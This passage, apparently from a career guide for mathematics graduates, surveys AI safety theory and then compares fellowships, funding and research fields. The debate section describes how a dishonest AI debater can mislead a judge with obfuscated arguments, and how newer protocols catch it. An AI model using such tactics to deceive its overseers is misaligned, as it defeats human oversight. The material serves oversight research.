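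With n data points, a Bayesian learner multiplies the prior weight of each parameter setting by e^(−nL), where L is the loss per data point. Only settings within about 1/n of the solution's loss keep much weight, and their volume is proportional to n^(−λ). The region's total weight is therefore roughly e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives the leading terms of the free energy:

nL + λ log n.

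Learning favors the solution with the lower free energy. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, while a more accurate one has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 50.

| Data points (n) | Simple: 0.50n + 10 log n | Accurate: 0.49n + 50 log n | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 5,361 | Simple |
| 100,000 | 50,115 | 49,576 | Accurate |

The accurate solution lowers the loss by 0.01 per data point, but its extra complexity adds a penalty of 40 log n. Since n grows much faster than log n, the learner starts to prefer the accurate solution at about 43,000 data points. *Patterning* (2026) explains that when two solutions have the same loss, λ determines which one the learner favours. That isn't necessarily the safer one, because pleasing raters may be simpler than being right.

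Nobody can find the best possible parameters of a large network, so researchers use a local version of λ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) defines it for the region around a solution that is best only in its neighbourhood.

#### Correcting a reward model

The programme's best practical result concerns reward models, the networks that score outputs in RLHF. These tend to give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, set out to reduce this bias in a model with 9 billion parameters. They moved the trained parameters around slightly at random and recorded the loss on each of 74,508 training comparisons and on a set of test questions. If the loss on one comparison tends to rise and fall with the loss on the test questions, giving that comparison more weight in training should improve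 the test result. They used these covariances to calculate a weight for every comparison, then trained the model again with those weights.

Accuracy rose from 42% to 57% on questions where the worse answer has the more impressive style, but fell from 88% to 74% where the better answer does, and overall accuracy barely changed. The researchers also used the weights to help explain a 44-point drop in accuracy on the easy questions about safety-related requests that a model should answer. They suspected that the cause was 2,112 comparisons in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred answer was at least twice as long. Restoring those comparisons to their normal weight removed about two-thirds of the drop. The original weights worked nearly as well on a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family, but improved a model from another family by only about 3 points.

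A method that doesn't use the theory has done about as well. SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside a reward model, gained up to 13 points on the same type of question and needs no training. Wang and colleagues used about 2,000 hours on advanced chips to estimate the covariances, and then had to do a full retraining. But their method can target any bias that a benchmark can measure, even if nobody knows which feature to suppress, and the weights can be reused for other models in the family. They also cite Sutton's bitter lesson to support calculating the weights instead of following the usual practice of using human and machine labour to collect more comparisons and discard the bad ones.

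#### Doubts about λ

The free energy formula describes a Bayesian learner with a lot of data, whereas developers train by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the loss. Wang and colleagues also made much larger changes to the weights than their approximation strictly allows. They accept that the theory gave only a direction for the change, and that it was their experiments that showed the direction is useful for changes that large.

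Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, question how researchers estimate λ in large models. The standard method draws random parameter settings near the trained ones and averages their loss. In Pythia-1B, a public billion-parameter language model, the usual draws moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. Restricting the draws to stay close enough to the trained weights to prevent this produced an estimate that reflected only the prior the researchers had chosen.

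Ji and colleagues confined the draws to a region where the predictions held steady. They then compared the geometry with a circuit for matching brackets that they had identified separately by intervening on parts of the network. Across 154 saved stages of training, changes in how steeply the loss rose around a component correlated with changes in the component's importance, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. But most of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model, and steepness is an older, simpler measure than λ. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to λ, correlated with importance across components in general but did not reflect the growth of a component already in the circuit.

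Exact values of λ are also hard to obtain. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds for solutions that an earlier formula didn't cover, in networks far simpler than a language model. For now, λ is more useful for suggesting experiments than for certifying anything about a frontier system.

### Belief states inside transformers

Computational mechanics grew out of physics and studies how much of the past a predictor has to remember. Suppose a machine has two hidden states. It prints 0 with probability 90% in state A and 50% in state B. After each digit it switches state with probability 10%. An observer who starts with no idea of the state and sees a 0 should raise the probability of state A from 50% to 64%, then lower it to 61% to allow for a switch. The chance that the next digit is 0 is now 75%. The 61% is the observer's belief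 state, and the observer can forget the digits because it contains all the information in the past digits that helps predict future ones.

With three hidden states, a belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For some machines, the points an observer can reach form a fractal. In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the output of such a machine without ever showing it the hidden states. They then looked for a fixed linear map from the network's internal activity to the triangle, and found one that reproduced the fractal. This is an impressive success on the prediction test, because few people would have expected a fractal there without the theory.

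The match with the ideal isn't exact, partly because of the network's design. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) shows how attention, the mechanism that combines information from different positions in a text, modifies the ideal updates.

*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to agents that respond to each other. Each agent is a simple automaton that has a hidden memory and turns inputs into outputs. An observer who treats the agents as a single system needs a probability for every combination of hidden states. Ehrlich and colleagues proved that if the agents start out uncorrelated, a separate belief about each one is enough. For ten agents with three hidden states each, this reduces the number of independent probabilities to track from 59,048 to 20.

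A transformer trained on two such agents stored its beliefs about them in separate parts of its activity, and a linear readout recovered both almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced its belief about one agent with a belief taken from a different sequence, its prediction moved about 98% of the way to the theoretical value. The edits didn't work for every process they tried, and grouping the outputs into coarser categories could eliminate the saving from storing the beliefs separately.

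In all these experiments the researchers had built the machine, so they knew its hidden states. Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind English text. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) raises the deeper problem that the theory doesn't predict how a network will generalise from its training sequences to others. This matters a great deal for safety, because developers worry most about situations that training didn't cover. The paper looks for an answer in the transformer's architecture, and the work on attention suggests that theorists can include architecture in the theory. Ehrlich and colleagues present their results as groundwork for seeking separable structure in pretrained models, which would be a much harder test.

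### Estimating behaviour without sampling

Misbehaviour that occurs once in a million runs is impractical to measure by running a network repeatedly and counting failures. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, wants to estimate the rate of such misbehaviour by reasoning about the network's weights.

ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument. Unlike a proof, it can treat two things as unrelated until someone finds a connection. If one neuron is active on half of all inputs and another on a tenth, the first estimate is that they are active together on a twentieth. Evidence that they respond to the same feature would raise that estimate.

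Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, developed a method for estimating the average output of simple layered networks over normally distributed inputs. For one neuron that adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero, a formula gives the average. If the total has mean 0 and variance 1, the average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging 10,000 sampled inputs would typically miss this by about 0.006. In a deeper network the activity no longer follows a bell curve, so the method tracks its distribution from layer to layer, using averages, covariances and, for greater accuracy, higher-order quantities called cumulants that measure the departure from a bell curve.

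For a network of fixed depth with n neurons per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. Wu and colleagues proved that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε is small enough, so its advantage grows with the width of the network. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling.

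The method is particularly good at estimating the probability of rare events. Using roughly as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation would almost always find no cases. If the method worked on real models, developers could train them to avoid a disaster that had never occurred in testing.

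The main obstacle is that these networks had random weights and hadn't learned anything. Independence is a reasonable first guess about random weights, but training works by creating dependencies. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a tiny network to imitate another, but ordinary training was slightly more efficient, perhaps because their guarantees cover only random weights. They propose splitting a trained network's weights into a structured part and a random part, and using the record of training to find the structure. They also conjecture that, given this record, reasoning about the weights can match any other way of estimating a network's behaviour. For two chess programs, this would mean estimating, without playing a game, how often one beats the other. They call the conjecture bold and list trained networks as an open problem.

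Someone would also have to describe the inputs and the disaster in mathematical terms. This is practical for a board game but much harder for an AI assistant that reads people's email.

### Debate with guarantees

Debate theory studies the rules under which two AIs argue in front of a judge, rather than the inside of the network. The 2018 result by Irving, Christiano and Amodei depends on the debaters playing optimally, however much computation that takes. In 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can exploit an opponent whose computation is limited.

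Suppose x is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that x isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers from 2 to √x into ten ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. Under the original rules, the honest debater has to choose the range where the claim is false. She knows there is one, but neither debater can find it. This is called the obfuscated-arguments problem, and it appeared in experiments as well as in theory.

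*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules. The prover, Alice, still divides her claim into smaller ones, but the estimator, Bob, only has to give each a probability. Alice then chooses a probability to dispute and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that smaller claim, and a person judges the last one. In the example, Bob can say that each range has a one in ten chance of containing the factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't show he is wrong and gains very little.

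Bob could misuse this power by assigning low probabilities to many parts of a good argument, so Alice needs an argument that remains sound if a few parts are wrong. For example, one bad study doesn't change the majority if two-thirds of 99 published studies support a drug, but it does if only 50 support it. Under the rules, a fragile argument fails even when it is correct, which makes debate less useful but avoids accepting false claims.

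The definition of this stability condition caused an error in the main theorem of the paper's first version. Three researchers who have since become coauthors found and fixed it.

Those three and Brown-Cohen then designed simpler rules. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too fragile or picks one part of it to check, using odds calculated from the argument's structure. Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 studies support the drug, when most don't. At least 17 of her 66 must be false, so Bob has more than a one in four chance of picking a false one. If the argument has three such levels, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching her in each debate, and about 190 debates give him a 95% chance of catching her at least once. Checking every branch would mean judging 970,299 claims.

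Under these rules, honesty is each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. The earlier rules gave a weaker guarantee that held only on average over many questions. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol for this class of problems can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that it can only question. Further progress therefore depends on knowing something about how people judge.

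Critics can object that the proofs treat a person's answer to the final question as correct, though people make systematic mistakes. They can also object that the proofs show an honest debater has a winning strategy, but not that training will find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that work on scalable oversight should centre on learning. Li and colleagues partly answer the objection about training, because training is more stable when the best strategy doesn't depend on the opponent's. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that honest debaters who follow the rules can still disclose information in the transcript that they shouldn't.

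Experiments with language models in 2023 and 2024 gave some evidence that debate helps weak AI judges assess the output of other models, but they didn't test the newer rules. The closest thing to large-scale use of debate is a 2025 mathematics project, cited by Li and colleagues, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. Its purpose was to improve mathematical reasoning, so it is evidence of use in capabilities research more than in safety research.

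### How soon a wrong idea is exposed

ARC's theorists are among the researchers who find out fastest whether their predictions hold. Wu and colleagues calculated that without two adjustments, their method's error would stop shrinking as networks became wider, and this happened when they removed the adjustments. They could also compare every estimate with an average over 17 billion samples. In computational mechanics, a researcher can train a small transformer on a known process and check whether the predicted shape appears.

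Quick experiments don't expose every mistake. Researchers had estimated λ for language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters before Ji and colleagues made what they describe as the first comparison with an independently identified mechanism in a pretrained language model. A reward model can improve for reasons other than those in the theory, so success in practice doesn't establish what λ measures. Debate theory takes even longer to test. Mathematicians can find a faulty proof, as they did with the stability condition, but testing the theory's assumptions about human judgment requires experiments with people.

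Agent foundations also has proofs that people can check, but its more serious mistakes are likely to be in definitions, where there is often nothing to measure. For example, data about networks can't settle the dispute over the blackmailer. A graduate working on trained networks is much more likely to discover during a doctorate that an idea is bad and have time to replace it.

But fast checking also makes a problem like ARC's easier to delegate to an AI, which would leave less for a new researcher to contribute.

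### What the study of today's networks leaves out

If another design replaces the transformer, results about attention may become useless. But most of the mathematics is more general than the networks people test it on. Watanabe's theory applies to many statistical models besides neural networks, belief states apply to any predictor of a sequence, and debate theory would work with any debaters who respond to the same incentives. ARC's calculations depend more on the network's structure, so they would need the most rebuilding.

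A greater loss is that these programmes barely address goals. λ measures how tightly the data constrain a solution, and a network that pursues the wrong goal could have the same λ as one that pursues the right goal. A belief state describes what a predictor expects, but doesn't determine what an agent with those expectations should do. Debate gives each side an incentive to win, but we can't infer from that incentive what an AI trained this way would pursue afterwards. None of the programmes addresses how an agent should reason about an exact copy of itself, or when it should trust a more capable successor.

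Ehrlich and colleagues' work shows why a theory of agents may still be necessary. They prove that any joint process producing two streams of data can be described as two agents responding to each other. This includes two thermometers in the same room, so such a description can't show that a network, or anything else, contains agents with goals. The description helps with prediction when it reduces the number of quantities to track, but it could do that for the thermometers too.

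A theorist with a proposed definition of a goal could test it with the same kind of experiment. They could build some automata that steer towards an outcome and others that only react, train small transformers to predict both, and check whether they can use the definition to tell the two kinds apart by looking at the networks' internal activity. They would know within weeks if the definition failed, and a definition that failed on automata they had built themselves would be unlikely to work on a frontier system.

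## Jobs, funding and a trial period

In 2026 several organisations paid mathematicians to work on AI safety theory, usually for about three months at a time. Permanent jobs in agent foundations have been scarce since MIRI closed its team in 2024. A graduate entering the field has to plan for gaps between placements, and should find out whether the work suits them, without committing much time or money, before relying on it for income.

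### Fellowships in 2026

Dovetail, a small group led by Alex Altair and Alfred Harwood, offers the work closest to MIRI's old programme. Dovetail (2026) advertised a ten-week summer fellowship for about four to six people at £30 an hour. The advertised annual rate was £62,400, but ten full-time weeks come to £12,000, and any extension depended on further funding. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government agency, funded the fellowship on condition that fellows were UK residents and the work finished by mid-August. A year earlier, Dovetail (2025) offered only £36,000 a year, but with the prospect of a full-year stay for some fellows. Applicants must be ready for graduate-level mathematics. They don't need a background in AI safety (Oxford Mathematical Institute, 2026).

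Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, runs a taught course and a research fellowship. It offers $5,000 towards travel and housing for the course, which lasts three or four weeks, and $6,000 a month for the fellowship (*Announcing: Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs*, 2026). Iliad selects people by its estimate of their mathematical strength, and it told one person who asked that a physics degree and some proof-based courses would be enough. Iliad (2026) later added three more groups of fellows before the end of the year because it thinks timelines are short. One form, which takes about ten minutes, covers all three.

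Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), formerly PIBBSS, still uses the old name for its fellowship. The fellowship planned to take about 20 people to Cape Town from November (PIBBSS, 2026). It is mainly for people who have a doctorate or are close to one, so a new graduate would need comparable research experience. According to PrincInt, its summer programme in London paid $4,000 a month plus housing support.

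MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers, covers a wider range of safety work. MATS (2026) lists mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, so much of the work is related to scaling. But Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI, offered a track in summer 2026.

For comparison, *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute* (Almeida, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week for four months of experimental research and gives them about $15,000 a month for compute. AE Studio's *AIAF Fellowship 2026* (2026) describes a remote fellowship with six places, and Pivotal (2026) describes one in London that can continue for up to six months if a project goes well.

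| Fellowship | Length | Pay per full-time week | Also provided | 2026 deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dovetail | 10 weeks | £1,200 | | 17 May |
| Iliad | 11–14 weeks | about $1,400, for travel and housing | | 27 July to 19 October |
| PIBBSS, Cape Town | about 3 months | about $700 | housing, workday meals, flights | 20 July |
| MATS, autumn | 10 weeks | about $1,150 | housing, meals, travel, compute | 7 June |
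| Anthropic | 4 months | $3,850 | compute | groups started in May and July |
| AE Studio | 8 weeks | $1,500 | compute | 17 August |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks | about £670 or £890 | travel, weekday meals, £2,000 towards housing | 3 May |

These deadlines have passed, so a graduate would now be applying for 2027. Apart from Anthropic's programme, theory pays about as well as experimental work after accounting for rent, which Iliad fellows have to pay in London or the San Francisco Bay Area and MATS fellows don't.

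After a fellowship, people who can run experiments can apply for permanent posts at AI companies and government institutes, while a theorist usually has to apply for another fellowship. In 2024 MATS published interviews with people who hire for AI safety teams. They mostly wanted "iterators", who are good at running experiments and learning from them, and were less interested in "connectors", who turn theory into new lines of research. The interviews are two years old, and AI has since taken over much of the coding, but the preferences they describe match where the permanent jobs are.

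### Universities and grants

A doctorate offers the longest secure funding a young theorist is likely to get. Philosophy departments employ decision theorists, and some computer scientists work on the mathematics of interacting AI systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* lists Kiriaki Fragkia, who uses learning theory and game theory at Carnegie Mellon University to study how AI systems interact. The disadvantage of a philosophy doctorate is that departments judge students by the standards of philosophy journals, which don't include whether a paper would help anybody align a neural network. For people who already have a doctorate, PrincInt and the Fields Institute in Toronto advertised two-year posts on mathematical foundations for AI.

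The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for outside research, including theory, and offered grants of up to £1 million. A new graduate is more likely to benefit by working for a grant recipient than by applying alone.

Smaller grants go to individuals. On Manifund, people post a project and request a sum, and donors decide whether to fund it. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports AI safety work, gave Altair $60,000 for Dovetail's first fellowship. According to his *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, he had 14 applicants, interviewed four and accepted three, and a fourth fellow joined from an earlier project. By mid-February 2025 he had paid the four a total of about $24,000 for roughly 1,000 hours of research, at $25 an hour. The grant allowed him to keep all the money as salary, but he planned to spend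 it on the fellows. He hoped to raise enough to employ people full-time for at least a year.

### Demski after MIRI

Demski co-wrote *Embedded Agency* and was among the best-known people in the field when MIRI closed his team. When MIRI (2024) announced the closure, one reader asked how the researchers would support themselves. In August 2024 Demski still had no grant. He had lost much of his research time that year, first to MIRI's discussions about the team's future and then to applications.

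Demski opened a Patreon page to raise monthly donations. A commenter calculated that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level to earn a salary. That level seems to have been $50 a month, so a hundred supporters would have brought in $60,000 a year before fees. Others urged him to offer levels of $1,000 a month and more, and someone soon signed up for $500.

Demski recovered. He writes in his *Understanding Trust Project Update* of January 2026 that grants and donations he obtained during 2025 covered that year and the next, and he was asking for money for 2027. In spring 2025 he had supervised four people, two of whom co-authored a paper with him about when an agent can trust a modified version of itself. That paper treats self-modification as a special kind of action with known effects. In a second paper, he assumed that any action might disrupt the agent's reasoning. He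 had also written up some ideas closer to machine learning and found someone who wanted to test them.

Demski apparently spent about half a year without a research grant, even though he had a reputation and some savings. A graduate with neither would have found this much harder, particularly since Demski's colleagues lost their jobs at the same time and may have been applying to the same funders. A gap that long would use up all the pay from Dovetail's ten weeks for someone who spends £2,000 a month. It would be sensible to save six months' expenses before relying on grants, or to keep part-time teaching or programming work.

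### What carries over if the bet fails

The ability to find and check proofs is also useful in other fields. ILLC advertised seven ten-week places in 2026 through its *AI for Math Fund Summer Fellowship*, at $20,000 to $30,000 each, on projects such as automated theorem proving and formal verification. That is more per week than any safety fellowship in the table except Anthropic's. But much of this work makes AI better at mathematics, so a person who left theory for it might be moving into capabilities research. Such work may also reduce what employers will pay people for proofs.

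Learning Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs, seems worthwhile in either case. Altair tried to hire people to translate the proofs of two theorems into Lean. Many were interested, but he dropped the idea because it looked far too expensive for what he would get. A theorist who can do this with AI help can check their own work more cheaply and has a skill to offer employers outside AI safety.

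Publications are useful outside the field if people there recognise the venue. Altair's first fellows wrote posts for the forum LessWrong but no papers. He thinks the forum's AI safety community is mostly wrong to publish so little in academic venues, and he is open to the argument that aiming for papers would produce more results. The case for papers is stronger for a new graduate, because a hiring committee in economics or computer science can judge a refereed paper without knowing who anyone on LessWrong is.

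Programming is the most transferable skill, but agent foundations doesn't teach it. Dovetail's research is purely mathematical and involves no machine learning. A graduate who spends three years there without writing code will be less employable in experimental safety work than when they started, so it's worth setting aside perhaps a day a week to train and test small networks.

Reputation carries over least. In *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) expected about 35 people at the field's third conference. Being known to them helps a lot with getting the next fellowship but hardly at all with getting a job at a bank. PIBBSS advertises that its former fellows have gone to places including Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and Harvard. But it has had more than 73 fellows, and the list doesn't show where most of them ended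 up or whether they needed the fellowship to get there.

### Why progress is hard to judge

In *Agent foundations*, Altair argued in 2025 that his field is unlike both science and mathematics. He wants to understand a real phenomenon, agents, but his methods are almost entirely mathematical. He reads mathematics books and tries to formulate and prove theorems, and he has never thought he needed an experiment.

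He gives two main reasons. The first is that powerful agents don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to build for an experiment, while today's models don't display the phenomenon he is trying to understand. The second is that he doesn't think he is short of data. People already know the mathematics of computation and how learning algorithms work, but they don't understand what follows from that knowledge. He compares this to the theory of computation. Once people had a good definition of a computer, they could prove important facts about computers without building one. He thinks Charles Babbage's contemporaries could have worked out that theory if they had believed the world depended on it.

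A critic who doesn't work in AI safety replied that Altair, like Ngo with Newton and Darwin, had picked a success for his comparison. The critic argued that most elegant mathematics never finds a use, and that computation may be unusually easy to define. Researchers also have agents to study already, because humans are partly agents and so are current AI models, which anyone can query cheaply. A theory with no implications for either might have none for the first powerful AI, which may be just as messy. The critic thought that researchers perhaps most need evidence on how far the models people want to align behave like agents.

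One commenter defended armchair work by citing examples such as Galileo's concept of instantaneous velocity, Einstein's thought experiments and information theory. The commenter argued that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that the few great conceptual successes account for a large share of scientific progress. The critic answered that such ideas became reliable because scientists tested them, fixed some and discarded others.

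Altair replied that by "experiments" he hadn't meant all contact with reality. He worries constantly about whether his assumptions are realistic, and he intends to apply a theory once he has one that makes strong claims. After more than three years he didn't have one, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more. A mathematician in the discussion gave a more concrete answer. He had predicted that a language model, without further training, would be fairly good at predicting sequences drawn from the distribution that Solomonoff's ideal predictor uses, and an experiment apparently confirmed it. He called the connection very loose, but the example shows that someone can use ideas from this tradition to make and test a prediction about existing models.

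Altair is right that researchers may need a concept before they can design a good test of it. But in the years before that test exists, an outsider can't easily tell a good theorist from a bad one, and the theorist may not be able to either. In his retrospective, Altair wrote, "In 3 years of research I have not produced a result". He had funding and people who wanted to work in his groups, but he had often seen others repeatedly attract both when he thought they were clearly not a good use of the resources. A grant or fellowship therefore isn't proof that a graduate is good at the work.

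### A trial of three to six months

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, has long recommended starting with the smallest test of a career and moving on to larger ones only if it goes well. In this field, the smallest test is writing a research proposal. Dovetail asks applicants who reach the proposal stage to spend six to ten hours on one, and pays them £200. Anyone can do the same exercise without applying. Iliad's month-long taught course is the next step up, and its allowance covers some or all of the cost.

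A proper trial takes longer, and someone new to the field should allow six months. People on Altair's first fellowship took about three months to learn enough to start research, although Dovetail later advertised that this takes about six weeks. A newcomer who tries the field for only three months will therefore mostly find out whether they enjoy reading about it. Three months may be enough for someone who already knows the literature.

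**Choose one open problem.** Dovetail's 2025 advertisement suggests several. One was to adapt the theorem by Richens and colleagues about world models to a more plausible set of goals. Santiago Cifuentes became a Dovetail fellow that November and worked on extending such results. Another suggestion was to extend a theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd about control. Suppose X is the state of some system and C is what a controller's sensor reports about it. The theorem limits how far the controller can reduce the uncertainty, or entropy, of X:

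reduction in entropy ≤ best reduction without the sensor + I(X; C).

I(X; C) is the mutual information between the state and the reading. Dovetail wanted a version for several steps, or one that measures gains in utility.

**The path to impact should be written before the mathematics**, because half a day spent writing it can change the problem. For the control theorem, a first attempt might be that somebody proves the bound for many steps, shows that it limits what a trained network can do, and gives developers a way to make a model safer by restricting what it can observe. The second part of that path looks bad once one puts numbers in it. A page of English contains about 2,000 bits, so the bound would allow a model that has read one page to select one outcome from 2²⁰⁰⁰, which rules out practically nothing. The utility version looks more promising, because it could help to show when an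 AI system gains enough from another observation to justify stopping to make it.

One good trial project is to reproduce a known result, starting with a simple example. A switch is equally likely to be up or down. The controller's goal is the up position, and it can either flip the switch or leave it alone. Without a sensor, neither action makes the switch more predictable. With a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, each reading carries 0.53 bits of information. If the controller flips the switch whenever the reading is "down", the switch ends up in the wrong position 10% of the time. Its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, a reduction of 0.53 bits, which is the maximum possible under the theorem. Somebody who can't get from this example to the general proof in a few weeks has important evidence about whether the work suits them.

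The next step is to attempt a small new result. For example, the controller could take a second, independent reading after it has acted. This reading will be "down" 18% of the time, and in half of those cases the switch is really up, so flipping it doesn't help. The second reading therefore carries another 0.21 bits that the controller can't use by itself. But if it could also call a technician who always sets the switch correctly, calling whenever the second reading is "down" would cut failures from 10% to 1%. A reasonable goal for two or three months would be to find a general condition for when information is useful only to a system that can ask for help.

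**It helps to get criticism from inside and outside the field.** A theorist who has worked on the problem can find mistakes in the proof, while an outsider, such as a control engineer, is more likely to notice that somebody has already solved the problem. In this example, the outsider would probably say that decision analysts have studied the value of extra information since the 1960s, and ask what is new. It's best to send both people two pages by about the fourth month, while there is still time to use their answers, and to ask each for the strongest reason to stop.

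**The graduate then decides, using a standard written down at the start.** For example, they might continue if they finished the reproduction, proved one small claim that survived criticism, and found at least one outsider who wanted to see more. Someone who enjoyed the proofs but kept wanting data should probably try mathematics on trained networks next. Six months without a new theorem is common in this field and isn't enough reason to leave. Altair's first four fellows together produced two posts with original results in about three months, and he described those results as small. The following signs are more worrying.

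- The puzzle still has no stated link to AI. If the path to impact still amounts to "a better understanding of agency would help", nobody can find the weak step in it.
- The definitions exclude nothing. If a definition of an agent with goals also fits two thermometers in the same room, it won't help anybody find a dangerous goal in a network. A good test is to name, before proving anything, three things the definition should rule out.
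- Each failed proof leads to a new definition that makes the theorem true. This is sometimes how mathematicians find the right concept, but they should be able to explain why the new definition is better apart from rescuing the theorem.
- Only friends praise the work. In a field whose conference has about 35 people, it's easy to end up with an audience made up entirely of people who already agree, or who hope for the same encouragement in return.
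- The graduate keeps reading and never writes anything that somebody else could show to be wrong.

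## Comparing the options with numbers

A graduate who has judged the theory's record, the deadline and the alternatives can combine those judgments in a rough calculation that uses three numbers for each field.

- **P** is the chance that the field, once mature, would make an important difference, given all the other work people will do.
- **g** is the rise in the field's chance of maturing in time whenever its number of researchers doubles.
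- **N** is the number of researchers it has now.

If every doubling adds the same amount, the chance of maturing in time is a constant plus g × log₂ N. The slope of log₂ N is 1/(N × ln 2), where ln 2 is about 0.69. One more researcher therefore raises the chance that the field matures in time and makes a difference by about

P × g / (N × ln 2).

The formula divides by N to account for diminishing returns. Suppose g is 0.05 and a field grows from 50 people to 100. Its chance of maturing rises by 5 percentage points, with the first newcomer adding about 0.14 points and the fiftieth about 0.07. A person therefore adds more to a neglected field than to a crowded one, other things being equal.

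Here is an illustrative example.

| Field | P | g | N | Added by one more researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 0.10 | 0.05 | 50 | 1.4 in 10,000 |
| Scaling-adjacent work | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.7 in 10,000 |

The 0.10 is Dewey's estimate from *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. The other values of P and g are guesses. Both results are tiny because one person rarely decides whether a field succeeds, but only their ratio matters for choosing between the fields. Theory's result is twice as large, even though scaling-adjacent work has five times the P and twice the g, because the theory field is one-twentieth of the size. The results are equal if g for theory is 0.025, and theory's result drops to 0.3 in 10,000 if g is only 0.01.

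The comparison also assumes that success would be equally valuable in both fields. If a mature theory would remove twice as much risk as mature experimental methods, the result for theory would double.

### How many researchers there are

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates how many full-time researchers work on each line of safety research. It gives no estimate for agent foundations but lists eight names. It estimates 1–10 people for each of five related programmes (including Demski's work on trusting a modified successor), 3 for Vanessa Kosoy's programme, and 10 for theory about groups of AI systems. If the eight people listed all work full-time, the total is between 26 and 71.

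The total is rough because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and some people, including Demski and Wentworth, appear in more than one. The small entries are especially uncertain. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024), Altair said his group had averaged 2 full-time researchers that year, while the review had listed 1–10. Iliad planned a conference for about 35 people, which also suggests a field of this size.

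80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that "probably around 1,000" people work on alignment and control as a whole. This is consistent with Arb Research, which counts more than 500 people adjusting models' outputs through further training, mostly at AI companies, and 160–380 working on five kinds of interpretability. Those entries also overlap, and they leave out evaluation and control. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* counts "a few thousand" people working on the most important challenges from AI, which include more than alignment.

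| Count | N | Added by one more researcher, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, lowest | 26 | 2.8 |
| Theory, highest | 71 | 1.0 |
| Scaling-adjacent, without the 500 in further training | 500 | 1.4 |
| Scaling-adjacent, usual count | 1,000 | 0.7 |
| All important AI challenges | 3,000 | 0.2 |

Whether to include the 500 is debatable, because much of their work also improves the product. Without them, scaling-adjacent work ties with theory at N = 50, and the ranking reverses only if theory also has more than 50 people. Uncertainty about the counts therefore matters less than uncertainty about g, which could easily be wrong by a factor of five.

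Mathematics applied to trained networks should be estimated separately. Four of the review's entries roughly match it, with 26–120 people in total, so 75 is a reasonable middle figure. This work starts from the networks people actually train, so its P might be 0.20. If its g is 0.05, one more researcher adds 1.9 in 10,000, which is more than in either of the other fields, but both P and g are guesses.

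### What a value of g implies

Few people have an intuition about g, but under a simple assumption it corresponds to the chance that the present field will produce a mature theory in time. Suppose a single researcher would have had no chance of doing so, and each doubling of the field since then has added g to that chance. Fifty people are 5.6 doublings from one, so a g of 0.05 implies a chance of about 28%. A g of 0.01 implies about 6%, and the break-even value of 0.025 implies about 14%.

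Under Toby Ord's forecast, a method ready in the early 2040s has a little less than an even chance of arriving in time. Someone who accepts his dates would have to give the present field about a 30% chance of maturing by then to reach 14%, which looks high given MIRI's record. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's dates could not reach 14% without assuming that AI finishes the work.

The same check also raises a problem for the scaling-adjacent example. A thousand people are ten doublings from one, so a g of 0.10 implies that the field is practically certain to mature in time, which hardly anyone believes. A g of 0.05 implies a 50% chance and halves the result to 0.4 in 10,000. Theory then breaks even at a 7% chance of maturing in time, which on Ord's dates requires about a 16% chance of maturing by the early 2040s. That 16% is defensible but still optimistic. Keeping g at 0.10 errs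 in favour of scaling-adjacent work.

### Fit, harm, handoff and career capital

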